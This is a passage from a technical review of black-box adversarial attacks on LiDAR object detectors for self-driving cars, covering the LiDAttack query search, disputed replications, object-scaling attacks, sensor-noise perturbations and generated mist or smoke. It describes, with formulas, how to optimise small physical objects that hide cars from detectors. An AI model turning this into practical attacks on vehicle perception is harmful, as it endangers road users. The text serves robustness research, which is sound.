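An attacker who cannot see a detector's weights can attack it without a source model, either by running the target repeatedly to search for changes that lower its confidence (a query attack) or by applying a fixed rule that does not come from any detector, such as shrinking every car by a fifth. Both are black-box attacks, but neither tests transfer. A query attack fits its perturbation to the target's own outputs, so the perturbation does not have to carry over from another detector. Cheng and colleagues also used queries in their work on rooftop objects, but only to decide which of a source detector's gradient steps to keep. A fixed rule has no source detector either, but it can serve as an unoptimised baseline if several detectors receive the same altered scans.

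### How LiDAttack searches

Three studies have tested a query attack called LiDAttack, with very different results. Chen, Liao and colleagues (*LiDAttack*, 2024) designed it to hide an object or change its label by placing something small beside it.

The search starts with 20 candidates, each a few points scattered at random near the target object. The algorithm turns each candidate's points into a solid shape, simulates which points a LiDAR sensor would record from that shape, and adds them to the scan. It then runs the detector and reads *S*, the detector's confidence in the object. While the detector still recognises the object, a candidate's fitness is simply 1 − *S*. Once the object has disappeared from the output, the fitness becomes

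$$f = (1-S) + \frac{\alpha}{1+d_1} + \frac{\beta}{1+d_2},$$

where $d_1$ is the Chamfer distance between the added points and the object, $d_2$ is the distance among the added points, and α and β are weights. The search therefore looks for any success first and for a compact, well-hidden shape afterwards. If the detector gives the object a wrong label, *S* replaces 1 − *S*, which rewards a confident mistake.

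Fitter candidates have a better chance of becoming parents. The algorithm mixes the parents' coordinates, changes some at random and keeps the best of both generations. It then refines the survivors by simulated annealing, which tries small random changes and sometimes accepts one that lowers fitness, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The added points must stay within 20 cm of the object. Chen and colleagues tried adding 5, 10, 20 and 40 points.

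They do not report the total number of queries. With 20 candidates and 1,000 generations, the genetic search alone could run the detector 20,000 times for one object, and annealing adds more runs.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues define ASR as the share of attacks that succeed. An attack succeeds if confidence in the correct label falls below the detector's default threshold, or if the detector reports a wrong label with confidence above that threshold. The table gives the ASR for cars of moderate difficulty. PV-RCNN++ is a successor to PV-RCNN.

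| Added points | PointRCNN, KITTI (%) | PointPillars, KITTI (%) | PV-RCNN++, KITTI (%) | PointPillars, nuScenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 71 | 32 | 90 |
| 10 | 91 | 87 | 73 | 93 |
| 20 | 95 | 100 | 87 | 97 |
| 40 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

The attack works best on objects that return few points. With five added points, PV-RCNN++ loses 23% of easy cars on KITTI and 58% of hard ones.

These rates are surprisingly high compared with the white-box results of Zhang and colleagues, who added 164 points to each KITTI scan and left PointPillars with about 90% of its mAP. At 20 points per object, 164 points would be enough to attack eight objects. An attacker with the detector's gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so either that white-box attack was far from the strongest possible or LiDAttack's success rates are hard to reproduce.

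Chen and colleagues also printed an object that fits inside a 20 cm cube and tested it indoors against two ordinary objects of similar size. The table gives the share of scans in which each detector misidentified the target.

| Object beside the target | PointRCNN (%) | PointPillars (%) | PV-RCNN++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerpot | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Box | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| LiDAttack's object | 90 | 90 | 75 |

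This is one of the few physical tests with a proper unoptimised baseline, and optimising the shape clearly made a difference. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, so each object was probably scanned about 20 times, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper shows a single optimised object and does not say whether each detector had its own. If all three detectors were tested on the same object, at least two of the three results would probably be unusually strong transfer. In simulation, the attack's success falls sharply once the object turns by more than 10°. A shape whose effect depends so much on where the beams land might also depend on the detector.

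### Almost no effect on four other detectors

In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues reported that LiDAttack was the weakest of the five attacks they tested. It typically lowered AP by less than 2.6% on nuScenes and Waymo, while the white-box attacks lowered it by up to 91%. On nuScenes, AP for cars fell by at most 0.3% under LiDAttack. They concluded that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks.

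Their different way of counting success does not explain the gap. They exclude objects that the detector missed on clean data when they compute ASR, but the 2.6% is a loss of AP, which they compute without that exclusion. The exclusion would also have made little difference to the results of Chen and colleagues, whose detectors misidentified between 1% and 13% of objects without any attack. If a detector missed 8% of the cars without an attack, excluding those cars would lower an ASR of 95% to about 94.6%.

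The choice of AP over ASR matters more, but not enough to explain the difference. A detector that missed 95% of the cars would have a recall of at most 5%, and its AP would fall sharply. An attack that successful could leave AP within 1% of its clean value only if it targeted about one car in a hundred. On nuScenes, average confidence rose by 0.1% to 3.4% for all four detectors, both for cars and for the group of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. An average can rise when the least certain detections drop out, but LiDAttack searches for perturbations that lower confidence, so either the search failed or it was applied to very few objects.

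The dataset and detector can't explain the difference, because both studies attacked PointPillars on nuScenes. With 20 points, at least 95% of attacks on cars succeeded in Chen and colleagues' study, while Chandorkar and colleagues report a loss of 0.0% in car AP. The two versions of PointPillars were trained separately and had clean mAPs of 46.58 and 35.9, but it would be odd if the less accurate one were almost immune to the attack.

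The search budget is a more likely cause. At 40 ms per run, 20,000 runs take over 13 minutes. Attacking one object in each of Waymo's 40,077 validation scans would take a single processor about a year, so a benchmark on that scale needs a shorter search, a sample of the scans or many processors. The results for PV-RCNN++ show that the number of points also matters.

Implementation could matter just as much. The annealing rule printed by Chen and colleagues appears to have a reversed sign, so it always accepts a change that lowers fitness and often rejects one that raises it. Their released code may be correct, but anyone working from the printed formula would get a far weaker attack. The simulated scan also needs care. KITTI's beams are 14 cm apart at 20 m, so only one or two rows of them hit a 20 cm object. The gaps are wider with nuScenes' 32-beam sensor, so a small object could fall between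 two beams and add no points.

Chandorkar and colleagues also explain their result by saying that a "universal noise pattern" does not easily fool the detectors. Chen and colleagues' original LiDAttack is not universal, because it runs a new search for each object. The phrase may just be loose wording, but if Chandorkar and colleagues reused one pattern across many scenes, they ran a much harder test than the original.

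### A third test

*LiDAR-SHIELD*, from October 2026, used a version of LiDAttack on SECOND with KITTI scans. It allowed 20 points within half a metre of each target's box and at most 1,000 queries per target. SECOND kept 74.6% of its mAP, fairly close to the 65.3% to 71.7% it kept under the same framework's white-box attack, which added 300 points per scan.

This result falls between those of the other two studies, though its implications are closer to the first's. A search at most a twentieth as long as the original can do substantial damage, so a small query budget alone may not explain why Chandorkar and colleagues found almost none. But the larger margin makes the attack easier, and the description of *LiDAR-SHIELD*'s version does not mention the step that turns the points into a solid, scannable object. An attacker can do more with points placed anywhere than with points confined to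 a real surface. The experiment also has no control with 20 random points beside each target, so random placement might have caused part of the 25.4% loss without any search.

### Whether one weak attack shows robustness

LiDAttack's failure shows only that one search, with one budget, did not find harmful inputs. The white-box attacks in the same study show that such inputs exist for all four detectors and that some are easy to find with gradients, so the LiDAttack results do not establish that these detectors resist black-box attacks. Many of the image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues examined had similarly seemed robust because they were tested with weak attacks.

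Black-box attacks also include transfer attacks, such as the PointRCNN perturbations that halved SECOND's mAP, and Chandorkar and colleagues did not test any.

A failed prediction in the study is a further reason for doubt. Chandorkar and colleagues expected LiDAttack to work better on the two pillar-based detectors because their encoders use max-pooling. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each feature in a pillar, and a single added point can supply that value, although PillarNeSt combines it with the average. LiDAttack did not reduce either detector's car AP on nuScenes. The theory may be wrong, but adding points with a white-box attack removed most of PointPillars' car AP, so its encoder is clearly vulnerable to added points.

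Running the same implementation on PointPillars with nuScenes, using the settings of Chen and colleagues, would show whether it reproduces their 95%. If it did, the weak results on the newer detectors would be much stronger evidence that those detectors resist the attack. Plotting AP against the number of queries would also show whether the search had levelled off or stopped too early.

### One scaled dataset for three detectors

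Rule-based changes avoid these problems because they involve no search that can fail. *ScAR* (Lu and Radha, 2023) is the clearest example, and it changes the size of objects. Most labelled cars in driving datasets are close to one typical size, and Lu and Radha suspected that detectors learn a bias toward that size.

The "blind" attack scales every object and its ground-truth box by the same factor, using no information about the detector. On the same KITTI scans, scaled with a 20% change in object size, PointPillars fell from 73.76 to 26.81 AP, SECOND from 74.97 to 19.42 and Part-A² from 76.86 to 25.69. The three detectors lost between 64% and 74% of their AP.

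Much of this loss comes from the scoring threshold. If a detector finds a car scaled by a factor *s* but reports a box of the original size with the same centre, the IoU is $s^3$ for a shrunken car and $1/s^3$ for an enlarged one. The table compares these values with the share of previously detected objects that SECOND lost at the usual threshold of 0.7.

| Change in size | IoU if the detector reports the old size | Objects SECOND loses (%) |
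|---|---|---|
| −40% | 0.22 | 99.8 |
| −20% | 0.51 | 77.2 |
| −10% | 0.73 | 21.0 |
| +10% | 0.75 | 9.1 |
| +20% | 0.58 | 36.5 |
| +40% | 0.36 | 90.4 |

The losses jump between 10% and 20%, where a box of the original size stops counting as correct. SECOND adjusts its boxes to some extent, since it still finds most objects that are 20% larger. But the attack mainly shows that detectors estimate unusual sizes poorly, and a self-driving car would often still detect that something was there.

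Lu and Radha also tried an attack that uses the detector's outputs to find the smallest harmful size change for each object. On SECOND, it succeeded 81.3% of the time with an average size change of 9.9%. Shrinking every object by 20% without querying the detector succeeded nearly as often, 77.2% of the time, but took about twice the size change.

Retraining on objects of many sizes almost removed the weakness. SECOND's AP on the scaled scans rose to 75.60, slightly above its original score on clean scans. The three detectors evidently failed together because their training data had the same gap, as with Tu and colleagues' rooftop objects. Lu and Radha trained without the usual data augmentation, which varies the training scans, so publicly released detectors may cope better. A perturbation that happens to make cars look larger or smaller could be mistaken for one that transfers, even though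 any detector trained on KITTI would fail in the same way.

### Changes within a sensor's normal error

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, also altered their scans without using a detector. They then tested five detectors, including the one in Baidu's Apollo software. They wanted to imitate a sensor that is working properly, so they took the sizes of the changes from manuals and earlier measurements. The manual for one 64-beam sensor lists a distance accuracy of 5 cm, and they moved points by no more than 2 cm, either across the whole scan or only on labelled obstacles. In some tests they moved all the chosen points on an obstacle in the same direction. They also deleted one point in 10,000. To imitate a change of colour or material, they removed 60% of an obstacle's points or added 67%.

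Randomly moving points by less than 2 cm changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%, and larger, more targeted changes altered it by up to 23.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the white-box results for SECOND, which kept at least 95% of its mAP when Zhang and colleagues moved points by up to 3 cm, because obstacle count and mAP measure very different things. A detector may report many boxes with confidence just above its cut-off, and a tiny movement can push some of them below it. If most of those boxes were doubtful or false, the count changes a lot but mAP hardly changes. The 17.5% is also the largest change that Pham and colleagues found for these small random movements, so it is weak evidence of how a typical detector behaves.

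This test measures how much a detector's output varies under ordinary sensor noise. Before attributing the effect of an attack with a 2 cm budget to a source model, researchers should compare the effect with that variation, measured on the same detector and in the same way.

### Rules that depend on the detector's own boxes

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari applied one set of rules to six detectors, but the detectors did not receive the same perturbed scans, because the program perturbs the points inside the boxes that each detector predicts on the clean scan. A detector that predicts larger boxes therefore receives larger changes, and if a detector misses a pedestrian, the program leaves that pedestrian's points unchanged. Using the labelled boxes would have given all six detectors the same input and made the results a much better baseline for transfer.

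The changes are also large. In the stronger of two settings, the program alters half as many points as each object contains. Moving randomly chosen points towards the centre left the detectors with about 75% of their clean mAP. The most damaging change, which was usually deleting the outermost points, left them with less than half.

All six detectors withstood the test with random directions, but it limited each point's movement to 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 4.7 cm for a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.6 m high. Movements towards the centre had no such limit, so a point on the bumper could travel about 2 m. Random movements of the same length might have done as much damage, so the results don't show that direction matters.

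PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the most mAP under these cruder changes. PointRCNN was among the weakest under white-box attacks that moved points, so a detector can be vulnerable to attacks that use its own gradients and still detect objects relatively well when they lose their outlines. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found no clear link between a detector's representation and its robustness.

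### Mist and smoke

In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a 32-beam sensor to record water mist and smoke around a car, then trained a network to generate similar point clouds. They attached the generated clouds to vehicles in KITTI scans. A simulated sensor then kept only the nearest point in each direction, so the clouds added points and hid parts of the vehicles.

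The generator determines the shape of the mist without using any detector's gradients. But the attacker also chooses the position and density that work best on the target detector, so this is a query attack with very few parameters.

| Detector | Water mist: ASR (%) | Smoke: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 93.26 | 86.99 |
| PV-RCNN | 86.34 | 87.27 |
| Part-A², with preset box sizes | 92.05 | 90.95 |
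| Part-A², without preset box sizes | 89.63 | 87.53 |

The rates are high and very similar, although the detectors process points in different ways. The search had few settings to choose from, so it may have picked nearly the same mist for every detector, but the success rates alone don't show whether it did. Testing every detector with the mist chosen for PointPillars would turn the experiment into a transfer test with little extra work.

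Even a strong result in that test could reflect a limit of the sensor rather than a weakness in the detectors, because dense mist stops laser light from reaching the car, and a detector cannot find a car that returns no points. An experimenter could check this by deleting the points the mist would hide, without adding mist. If the detectors did just as badly, the missing points would explain the result, and no choice of source model could have made much difference.
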